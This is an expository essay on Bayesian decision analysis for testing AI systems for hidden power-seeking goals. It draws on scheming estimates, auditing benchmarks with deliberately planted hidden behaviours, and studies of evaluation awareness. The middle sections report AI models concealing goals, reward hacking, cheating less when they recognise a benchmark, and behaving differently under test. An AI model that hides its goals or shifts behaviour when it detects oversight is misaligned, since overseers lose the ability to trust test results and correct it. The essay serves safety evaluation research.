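Jeffrey rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He argued that no scientist can accept the vaccine hypothesis in a way that suits both the doctor and the vet, and that adopting the strictest standard anyone might need would give the wrong answer to everyone else. Scientists should therefore report a probability and let each user combine it with how bad an error would be for them. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that to report that the probability is p is to accept the hypothesis that it is p, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that his view had great difficulties, including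 that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation.

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is good for publishing test results. A tester who announces only that a system is safe has applied a loss table that nobody else can see. Publishing the probabilities and the likelihood ratios behind them lets a hospital and a games company each make their own decision.

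But someone has to choose the tests before there is any probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take inductive risks throughout their work, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. Officials who later read the results can't weigh choices they never hear about, so Douglas concludes that scientists must themselves consider the consequences of error.

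The same applies to test plans. The plan with 19 grading runs and 1 oversight run had a 40% chance of missing a power-seeking system. A customer who saw only the final probability wouldn't know that another plan would have cut that chance to 1%. Whoever draws up the plan needs to know the costs of error first, preferably from the people who will bear them.

Douglas also accepts Hempel's point that value judgements have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis. In the running example, the 1,000 belongs in the loss table and is not a reason to raise the 1% prior. A developer who raises the prior to 5% "to be safe" and then multiplies it by 1,000 has counted the same worry twice.

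### A precedent from drug trials

Drug trials are an example of setting the costs of error from data. A trial can lead to approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally limit the probability of the first error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated the limit that would minimise the expected cost of both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, the limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

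An earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows how such figures come about. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing. Rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo put both on one scale using national health statistics:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

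Years count for more when the condition is more disabling, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment, which serves as the harm per patient of approving a useless drug. The severity of the disease serves as the harm per patient of rejecting a good one, and is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, 0.49 for cirrhosis and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Rejecting a good drug is therefore about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one in pancreatic cancer, and somewhat less harmful in prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo multiplied these harms by the number of patients, added the harm done during the trial, and looked for the sample size and threshold with the lowest expected total. For cirrhosis, that threshold was 16.6%.

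They also ran the calculation backwards, starting from a conventional trial and working out which disease it would suit. A trial with the 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug would be optimal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 diseases they studied. An AI developer can use the same method to work out what its own release decisions imply about the costs of error. A developer that puts the probability of power-seeking at 1%, and retrains and releases the system anyway, is treating the disaster as less than 93 times as bad as wrongly withholding a good system (1,860 divided by 20), even if nobody there has written that down.

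The precedent has limits. Montazerhodjat and Lo gave equal priors of 0.5 to the drug working and not working, so they didn't have to deal with a hypothesis at 1%. They had national statistics on death and disability, whereas a developer has no comparable data on systems with hidden goals and has to rely on judgement. They also point out that the parties weigh the losses differently: someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than the shareholders of a company that could face a lawsuit. With AI systems, the developer bears most of the loss from withholding a system, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. If the table counted only the developer's own losses, the 1,000 in the last column would be much smaller.

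### How probable is hidden power-seeking?

A serious estimate of the prior can be much higher than the 1% in the running example. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a rough estimate of about 25% for the probability that an advanced system would perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. This estimate assumes that the system is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, and that its developers trained it with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

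Carlsmith is concerned mainly because performing well in training may help a system gain power, whatever it wants the power for. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead to good behaviour in training, and training might well produce one of them. But the strategy may not work, because training could keep changing the system's goals even while it plays along, and it might never gain the power. Plotting also takes extra reasoning, which could hurt the system's performance, so training may select against it. Carlsmith thinks that training on shorter tasks could lower the risk and that greater capability would raise it.

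A developer can't just copy the 25%, because it may not be sure that its system meets the conditions. If it thinks there is a one in ten chance that they hold, and ignores the chance of power-seeking if they don't, it gets a prior of 2.5%. The table shows the expected losses for four priors, with the remaining probability split 60 to 39 between the other two goals.

| Prior for power-seeking | Release | Retrain | Withhold | Best decision before testing |
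|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 2.2 | 20.0 | Retrain |
| 1% | 13.9 | 11.2 | 19.8 | Retrain |
| 2.5% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 19.5 | Withhold |
| 25% | 253 | 251 | 15.0 | Withhold |

The highest prior is 250 times the lowest, but the best decision changes only once, at a prior of 1.8%. Two people who put the probability of power-seeking at 3% and 25% would therefore make the same decision about an untested system. They may still disagree about which tests to run, because the ranking of the tests also depends on the prior and the stakes.

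Carlsmith warns in his report that a system that cares only about being rewarded can also fake good intentions, or even try to escape human control, if that would bring the reward, especially when its tasks run for a long time. For a system with the freedom to work on such long tasks, the loss of 10 for releasing an approval-seeker, in the middle column of the loss table, would be too low.

### Tiny probabilities and huge losses

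The method depends on multiplying small probabilities by large losses, and this is also its weakest point. Suppose a colleague proposes a fourth goal hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million and a loss of a billion. This hypothesis adds 1,000 units to the expected loss of releasing or retraining, so the developer should withhold the system. If new evidence made the hypothesis a hundred times less probable, the colleague could restore the result by describing a disaster a hundred times as bad. This problem, in which whoever imagines the largest loss controls the decision however weak their evidence, is usually called *fanaticism*.

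Jeffrey finds this pattern in Pascal's wager, which recommends faith in God because the possible reward is so great, and in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends inquiry even though it may be futile. For amusement, Jeffrey gives knowledge a value of 1,000 and calculates that inquiry is then rational even if the chance of success is only 0.001. Few people mind that conclusion because inquiry requires little sacrifice, but withholding every AI system about which someone can tell a frightening story would require a lot.

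Part of the answer is that many far-fetched disasters cancel out. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the objection that their reasoning about catastrophes would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses balance. The colleague's fourth hypothesis may cancel out in the same way, if a disaster caused by withholding the system is equally easy to imagine. Power-seeking is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith describes how training could produce it, and it is hard to think of an equally good reason why shelving a power-seeking system would do as much harm as releasing it.

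Ord and colleagues' main argument goes against people who dismiss a danger because the calculated probability is tiny. An expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has assumed that the calculation is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the argument.

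One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. A key analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the total chance of error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis calculated. The reasoning did have a gap, which nobody fixed until the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated the survival of the planets and stars we see as evidence of safety, but observers would find themselves among the survivors even in a universe where such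 disasters were common.

Suppose a developer has an argument that the probability of power-seeking in its system is one in a million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the probability of power-seeking would be 5% in that case, the overall probability is 0.05%, or 500 times as high. The same correction raises an estimate of 1% only to 1.04%. So the correction matters for very small estimates, including the posteriors a developer can reach by multiplying together a string of clean results.

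It also has no effect when there is no reason to lean one way. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post on the same problem, gives the example of a lottery. Someone may have misunderstood how the lottery picks its winner, or it may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's tiny chance of winning stays the same.

None of this limits the size of the loss, which is the other factor in the multiplication. The argument for that size can be wrong too, but if there is even a 1% chance that the loss is a billion, the expected loss given the disaster is still at least ten million.

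### Caps, ranges and floors

The direct remedy for fanaticism is to cap the losses. If no entry in the table can exceed 1,000, a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can never add more than 0.001 to an expected loss, however terrible the disaster it describes. But the developer can then no longer distinguish between disasters above the cap. If the cap is set at the level of a serious industrial accident, the end of humanity counts as no worse than that accident. Ord and colleagues count the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment, the probability of that outcome would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million, and a low cap would remove this requirement. The level of the cap can also change the decision. If the true loss from power-seeking in the running example were very large, the developer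 would retrain under a cap of 1,000 and withhold under a cap of 2,000.

The developer could also use ranges instead of single numbers. They might put the prior between 0.1% and 5% and the loss between 200 and 5,000, then repeat the calculation at the extremes. If the same decision has the lower expected loss throughout, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. In this case it does, because retraining is better at the low end, with an expected loss of 1.4 against 20 for withholding, while withholding is better at the high end, with 19 against 251. This result reflects the uncertainty honestly, but it doesn't settle which decision is better, and the developer still has to make one.

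For cases where nobody can justify a prior, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. In the loss table, the worst outcome is 1,000 for releasing or retraining and 20 for withholding, so the minimax decision is to withhold. It would still be to withhold if power-seeking had a probability of one in a billion, which is fanaticism again. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since anyone who follows it acts as if whatever they decide will have its worst outcome. He allowed that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when.

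A floor on priors guards against a developer talking itself into a probability so low that the hypothesis drops out of the plan. The developer decides in advance that no hypothesis on the list will start below, say, 0.1%. Ord and colleagues' argument supports something like this, since few arguments about an AI system's goals are reliable enough to justify a probability of one in a million. The drawback is that even a far-fetched hypothesis gets the minimum probability once someone adds it to the list. A hundred such hypotheses at 0.1% each would take up 10% of the total probability, and without a cap on losses any one of them could dominate the decision.

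The floor should therefore cover only hypotheses for which someone can describe how training might have produced the goal. It should also apply to a group of merged hypotheses as a whole, before anyone splits the group. Otherwise a developer who thought power-seeking almost impossible could list ten versions of it and end up with the same 1% as in the running example.

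## Estimating how a system with a dangerous goal would behave in each test

In the running example, the oversight test flags a power-seeking system in 60% of runs. Every score for that test depends on this number, which is the hardest one in the table to measure. A developer can estimate how often the test flags a harmless system by running it on older systems with long, uneventful records. But there may be no confirmed case of hidden power-seeking that arose in ordinary training to run the test on. The main substitute is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden goal.

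### Models trained to hide something

In an *auditing game*, one group plants a hidden goal or behaviour in a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective.

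Four teams are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Three of them succeeded, which is 75%, but if every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 95%. The teams also all examined the same model, so the game can't show how much detection varies from one model to another. The same people can't play again once they know the answer.

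Sheshadri and colleagues therefore varied the models and automated the auditor. Their AuditBench consists of 56 versions of the openly available language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, criticising proposed AI regulation or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations showing it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Some of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained all of them again, this time not to confess. This second round gave every model examples of good answers and, for half of them, also marked confessions as bad answers, which worked better than the examples alone.

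The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. At the end it wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the auditor prompts the target. *Text completion* has the target continue a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format. *User sampling* has it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Prefilling* lets the auditor write the first words of the target's answer. Each came in a plain version and an assisted one, where a helper model produced many varied prompts. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, an existing program for automated audits. The *white-box* tools read or alter the target's internal activity. One of them, *honesty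 steering*, pushes that activity towards the pattern found in honest answers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits, all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

These averages combine very different results for different models. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but it helped much less with models trained on conversations. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder second round of training. On models given the stricter second round, which used confessions marked as bad, they did worse on average than plain chat. The hardest models to audit were trained on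 conversations and given the stricter second round. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time, averaged over the tools, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat on these models, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools failed because the auditor misused them or followed false leads. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have. Auditors with Petri transcripts relied on them too much. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with plain chat, but they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with plain chat. When a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems, a white-box tool pointed to the format of such problems, but the auditors kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles.

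### From detection rates to likelihoods

A developer can use an audit's success rate on a benchmark to estimate how likely the audit is to flag a system that has the dangerous goal. Suppose the audit tests for power-seeking and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless systems (an invented figure). If it catches 86.6% of power-seeking systems, the rate for assisted text completion on the easiest group of models, a clean result lowers the probability of power-seeking from 1% to 0.14%. If it catches 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.82%. The developer's conclusion therefore depends heavily on which of the benchmark's models the real system resembles.

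Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rates fill in only one row of the table of outcome probabilities and can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. For that, the developer also needs to run the audit on the original model, before any behaviour was planted, and count how often the auditor still reports a dangerous goal. Honesty steering might do badly on this measure too, given how many false confessions it produced.

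Another measurement in AuditBench is a closer guide for a single test such as the oversight test. Sheshadri and colleagues put each of their models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. They did the same with the original Llama. A developer can copy this by training several models to seek power, then running the oversight test many times on each and equally often on the original model. The flag rates for the trained models and the original model estimate the two likelihoods.

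The number of models matters more here than the number of runs. A thousand runs on one test model measure that model's flag rate precisely but are of little use for predicting the next model's. AuditBench is large for a project of its kind, yet it has only four models for each behaviour. Keeping the models' rates separate is also better than averaging them, because cautious systems account for most of the misses in a long series of runs.

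### Why the rates may not transfer

A goal that someone planted may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. They gave each model one specific behaviour through a short, narrow round of additional training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internal activity. A goal that emerged gradually might leave more diffuse traces. They also used a single base model for their main results and developed the tools using 12 of the 56 models.

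Some planted behaviours are also easier to detect than a dangerous goal would be. Flattery and self-promotion appear in ordinary answers, so an auditor can reliably find them through plain chat. A power-seeking system that does good work for now would give the auditor much less to notice. A developer can train a model to seek power, but its behaviour will reflect the developer's own idea of how such a system acts.

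AuditBench gives a rough sense of the size of the error. The behaviours were the same in every group and only the training method differed, yet the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future systems, and they recommend validating tools on many kinds of model. For a developer who has to put a number in the table, the hardest group's average is a better starting point than the overall average, though it may still be too optimistic.

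### Inferring behaviour from other evidence

A developer can also try to work out the goal from what the system already does, then use it to predict what the system would do in a test. Bou and colleagues, whose Alignment Auditor appeared earlier as an example of updating over a continuum of hypotheses, give each candidate reward function a set of weights θ on features of a text. For two completions of the same prompt, the probability that the system prefers the first is

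P(first preferred | θ) = σ(α θ·Δφ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here Δφ is the difference between the features of the two completions, and α sets how closely choices follow rewards. If the two completions have equal rewards, the probability is 0.5, and if α θ·Δφ is 2, it is 0.88. This formula gives the likelihoods without requiring an example of a system with each goal.

If the distribution over the weights widens after a batch of comparisons, the new evidence may conflict with the old, or the model of rewards may be wrong. Bou and colleagues also split the uncertainty about any prediction into two parts. The first comes from noise in the choices and would remain even if the weights were known. The second comes from disagreement among the reward functions that still look plausible, and it equals the expected information gain from observing that choice. This second part is highest on prompts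 unlike the ones the method has learned from. To check an estimate, they add irrelevant keywords to a text, which should make a sound estimate less certain but makes one that relies on a shortcut overconfident.

The researchers knew the true reward for their detoxified model because it came from a toxicity classifier. When they trained the original model again with the inferred reward, its toxicity fell by about as much as it had with the true reward. This is good evidence that the method recovered an objective the model was openly pursuing. Hidden power-seeking is harder to recover. If none of the compared completions differ in a certain feature, such as whether the system has switched off its monitoring, the developer can't learn the weight on that feature from the comparisons. The method's prediction for the oversight test would then depend on the prior and on the developer's assumptions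 about related features.

Another source of evidence is how the system behaved earlier in training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied rare accidents, such as falls by a simulated humanoid. After 300,000 training episodes, their agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing could easily miss every fall, and a program trying to learn which starting positions were dangerous would have almost no examples. But the agent had fallen often when it was only partly trained, so Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on those early falls and used it to choose starting positions for testing the finished agent.

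In the median case, the predictor found a failure of the humanoid after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing, a 3,100-fold reduction. In a driving simulator it needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the median reduction was 198-fold. The predictor works without an estimate of how often the finished agent fails. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of situation x and h is how failure-prone the agent is. We can learn g from the weak agent's many failures, and g alone is enough to rank the situations.

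Uesato and colleagues could also estimate the overall failure rate, even though they tested mostly in difficult situations. They weighted each failure by how common its situation is in normal use, relative to how common it was in the tests. If a situation makes up 1% of normal use but 50% of the tests, each failure there counts as 0.02 of a failure. The estimate is right on average even when the predictor is poor, as long as the predictor never rules out failure in a situation where the agent can fail.

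The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues say that it is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable for a humanoid that loses its balance, because its training doesn't reward it for falling only when nobody is testing it. But a more capable power-seeking system might behave quite differently in a test from its weaker predecessors if it is better at recognising tests.

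### Concealment as lost separation

*Separation* is how much the probabilities of a test's outcomes differ between two hypotheses. A system that recognises a test may behave as if it had the intended goal, whatever its actual goal is, and in those runs there is no separation.

Suppose the developer measured the 60% flag rate on deliberately trained models, and the real system recognises the oversight test in a fraction r of runs where those models would not have. In those runs it raises a flag with probability 0.05, as a harmless system would, and in the other runs it behaves like the trained models. If the system seeks power, the probability of a flag is then 0.60 × (1 − r) + 0.05 × r.

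| Share of runs recognised (r) | Probability of a flag if power-seeking | Probability of power-seeking after a flag | Probability of power-seeking after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 10.8% | 0.42% |
| 50% | 0.325 | 6.2% | 0.71% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.1% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 0.050 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the outcome doesn't change the 1% prior. The developer could raise the loss from releasing a power-seeking system from 1,000 to a million, or apply any *consequence weight*, a multiplier that gives more weight to hypotheses with worse consequences. That would make the question more important, but this test still couldn't help answer it. Money for such a test would be better spent on making it more realistic or finding another one. At 90% recognition the test still has some value, though it would take 14 or 15 clean results to provide as much evidence as one clean result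 at 0%.

### How often systems recognise tests

Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models by showing them 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

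These scores can't directly replace r in the formula. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The scores depended on the choice of questions and the mix of transcripts as well. Some questions that worked well for one model performed close to chance with another, and transcripts of real use looked more authentic to every judge when Claude models had written them.

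Counting how often a system mentions that it is in a test underestimates how often it recognizes one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. In every model, a simple linear measurement of that activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, with a best score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test gave no sign that the model thought it was in a test. The internal measurement also did not predict which responses would mention being in a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 also had significant rates of evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words.

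Recognizing a test reduces separation only if it changes what the system does. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic has more recently tried to measure that influence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A developer needs that estimate to fill in the table of outcome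 probabilities.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measures the change directly. Given an easy way to cheat, Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The older model would therefore have been a very poor guide to how the newer one would behave in a recognisable test. If an honest system raised a flag in 2% of runs (again an invented figure), a flag would be 17 times as likely from Fable 5.2 as from the honest system without the sentence, but only 3.5 times as likely with it. The work took a couple of days, the comparison used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

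Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

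Many of them had misunderstood what the test was for. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed the aim, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models is a small sample.

This also affects the other rows of the table. If a harmless system misreads the oversight test and is flagged in 20% of runs instead of 5%, a flag favours power-seeking by 3 to 1 instead of 12 to 1, even if power-seeking systems behave as expected. So the developer should measure the flag rate for harmless systems on one as capable as the system under test, because an older system with a low flag rate may not recognise the test.

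### What a wrong flag rate does

A mistaken flag rate, like a mistaken prior, distorts both the choice of tests and the interpretation of their results. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) illustrates the first effect with a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. The method soon takes most of its measurements close to the objects when its model is correct, but clusters them where there is nothing to find when the model is wrong.

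Using a wrong model to interpret results does more harm than using one to choose tests. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that, in theory, choosing tests with a wrong model doesn't invalidate the conclusions if the experimenter later analyses the data with a correct one. The harm is limited to wasted runs. If the analysis also uses the wrong model, the conclusions may be wrong, and the method has no built-in way to detect this because it represents only uncertainty within the model, not uncertainty about whether the model is right.

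In the running example, suppose the system is power-seeking. If the 60% flag rate is right, one oversight run improves a forecaster's logarithmic score by 1.56 bits on average. But if the system nearly always recognises the test and raises a flag in only 5% of runs, while the developer still assumes 60%, one run worsens the score by 1.0 bit on average, because most runs come back clean and each clean result counts as evidence against power-seeking. Under the 60% assumption, the first run worsens the score on average whenever the true flag rate is below about 27%.

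A test that seemed more informative would do more damage. If the developer believed that the oversight test caught 90% of power-seeking systems, the developer would expect to gain 3.2 bits from it, but would lose 2.9 bits if the true rate were 5%. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the general point that the designs ranked as most informative can become harmful when the model is wrong, because they produce confident but incorrect conclusions. It also shows that adding noise to an experiment's results can make the experiment more valuable when the model is wrong, although statisticians normally assume that noise never does.

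One proposed remedy is to score experiments by how they perform when the assumed model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) defines an *expected generalized information gain*, which measures the information gained or lost relative to a true model that differs from the assumed one. It also proposes a measure that favours experiments likely to expose a faulty model. The 2026 paper gives the first measure a firmer theoretical basis. A developer would still have to specify what the true model might be by writing down several possible flag rates for the dangerous system, including one for the case where the test doesn't work.

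Barlas and colleagues change the updating rule instead. In their simplest variant, the experimenter raises each likelihood to a power ω before multiplying it by the prior. With ω = 0.5, evidence counts half as much on the logarithmic scale, and five clean oversight runs lower the probability of power-seeking to 0.12% instead of 0.013%. Their experiments cover outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are milder faults than a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Discounting evidence this way weakens good tests as well as bad ones, and enough clean results will still drive the probability towards zero.

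A developer can address the specific worry more directly by splitting the dangerous hypothesis in two. Sloman and colleagues observe that a hypothesis averaged over many versions is wrong from the outset for almost any actual case, since few cases behave like the average. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a power-seeking system would pass the oversight test as reliably as a harmless one, and a 70% chance that the 60% flag rate applies. Five clean runs then lower the probability of power-seeking from 1% to 0.31%, and further clean runs cannot take it below 0.30%. A flag would still raise the probability from 1% to 8%, compared with 11% without the split.

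## Scoring tests by the decisions they could change

A test helps the developer only if at least one of its outcomes would change the developer's decision. The *value of a test* is how much the expected loss falls when the developer can see the test's outcome before deciding. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information. Calculating it requires the priors, the flag rates and the loss table, and the running example now has all three.

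### One run of each test

For each outcome of the test, multiply each goal's prior by the probability of that outcome under the goal. Use these products as weights to add up the loss of each decision, and keep the smallest total. Then add the smallest totals for all the outcomes and subtract the sum from the lowest expected loss without the test. If ℓ(a, i) is the loss of decision a under goal i,

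value = minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ ℓ(a, i) − Σ_y minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ Pᵢ(y) ℓ(a, i)

In the last term the minimum sits inside the sum over outcomes y, because the developer can choose a different decision for each outcome.

If the oversight test raises a flag, the products are 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030, 0.39 × 0.05 = 0.0195 and 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. Retraining then contributes 2 × 0.030 + 1,000 × 0.006 = 6.06 to the expected loss, and withholding contributes 20 × 0.0495 = 0.99, so the developer should withhold. The same calculation applies to the other outcomes.

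| Outcome | Release | Retrain | Withhold | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading test, flag | 4.51 | 1.12 | 8.22 | Retrain |
| Grading test, clean | 9.39 | 10.08 | 11.58 | Release |
| Oversight test, flag | 6.20 | 6.06 | 0.99 | Withhold |
| Oversight test, clean | 7.71 | 5.14 | 18.81 | Retrain |

Without a test, the developer retrains, at an expected loss of 11.20. So

grading test: 11.20 − (1.12 + 9.39) = 0.69

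oversight test: 11.20 − (0.99 + 5.14) = 5.07

The oversight test is worth about seven times as much as the grading test, although the grading test yields 32 times as many bits of information. A clean grading result lets the developer skip an unnecessary round of retraining, which is a small benefit that occurs fairly often. An oversight flag comes up in only 5.5% of runs, but it can prevent a disaster.

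A better oversight test could also be worth much more. Knowing the system's goal for certain would be worth 11.2. An oversight test that flagged every power-seeking system and no others would be worth 10.0, while a perfect grading test would be worth only 1.2. The same calculation works for whole plans. If the developer makes the best decision after every result, the earlier plan with 19 grading runs and 1 oversight run is worth about 6.6, and the plan with 15 grading runs and 5 oversight runs is worth about 10.1.

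These values assume that the developer will act on the results. If the developer has already ruled out withholding the system, the oversight test is worth nothing, because retraining is the best remaining choice whether or not the test raises a flag. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) states as a general proposition that evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it. In the deployment it describes, findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed its production system only three times in five months. Repairs may therefore have been scarcer than information, although bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern.

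### How the ranking depends on the stakes

The 1,000 in the loss table was a judgement, so the developer should check how much the ranking depends on it. L stands for the loss from leaving a power-seeking system in use, with or without retraining.

| L | Best decision without a test | Value of one grading run | Value of one oversight run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Retrain | 0.69 | 0 |
| 500 | Retrain | 0.69 | 2.07 |
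| 1,000 | Retrain | 0.69 | 5.07 |
| 1,860 | Retrain or withhold | 6.24 | 10.23 |
| 3,000 | Withhold | 5.10 | 5.67 |
| 4,000 | Withhold | 4.10 | 1.67 |
| 6,000 | Withhold | 2.10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Withhold | 0 | 0 |

When L is below about 155, the oversight test has no value, because even a flagged system is more likely to be harmless than power-seeking, and the possible damage is too small to justify withholding it. Above 155, the value of the test is 0.006 L − 0.93, where 0.006 is the probability that the system is power-seeking and the test flags it, and 0.93 is the expected benefit lost by withholding harmless systems after false alarms. The oversight test becomes more valuable than the grading test when L exceeds about 270.

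The test's value peaks at about 10.2 when L is 1,860, where the developer is indifferent between retraining and withholding, so evidence in either direction is useful. Above 1,860, the developer would withhold an untested system, so the test can help only if a clean result justifies keeping the system in use. One clean result lowers the probability of power-seeking to 0.42%. Once L passes about 4,418, even that probability is too high to keep the system in use, and the test's value falls to zero.

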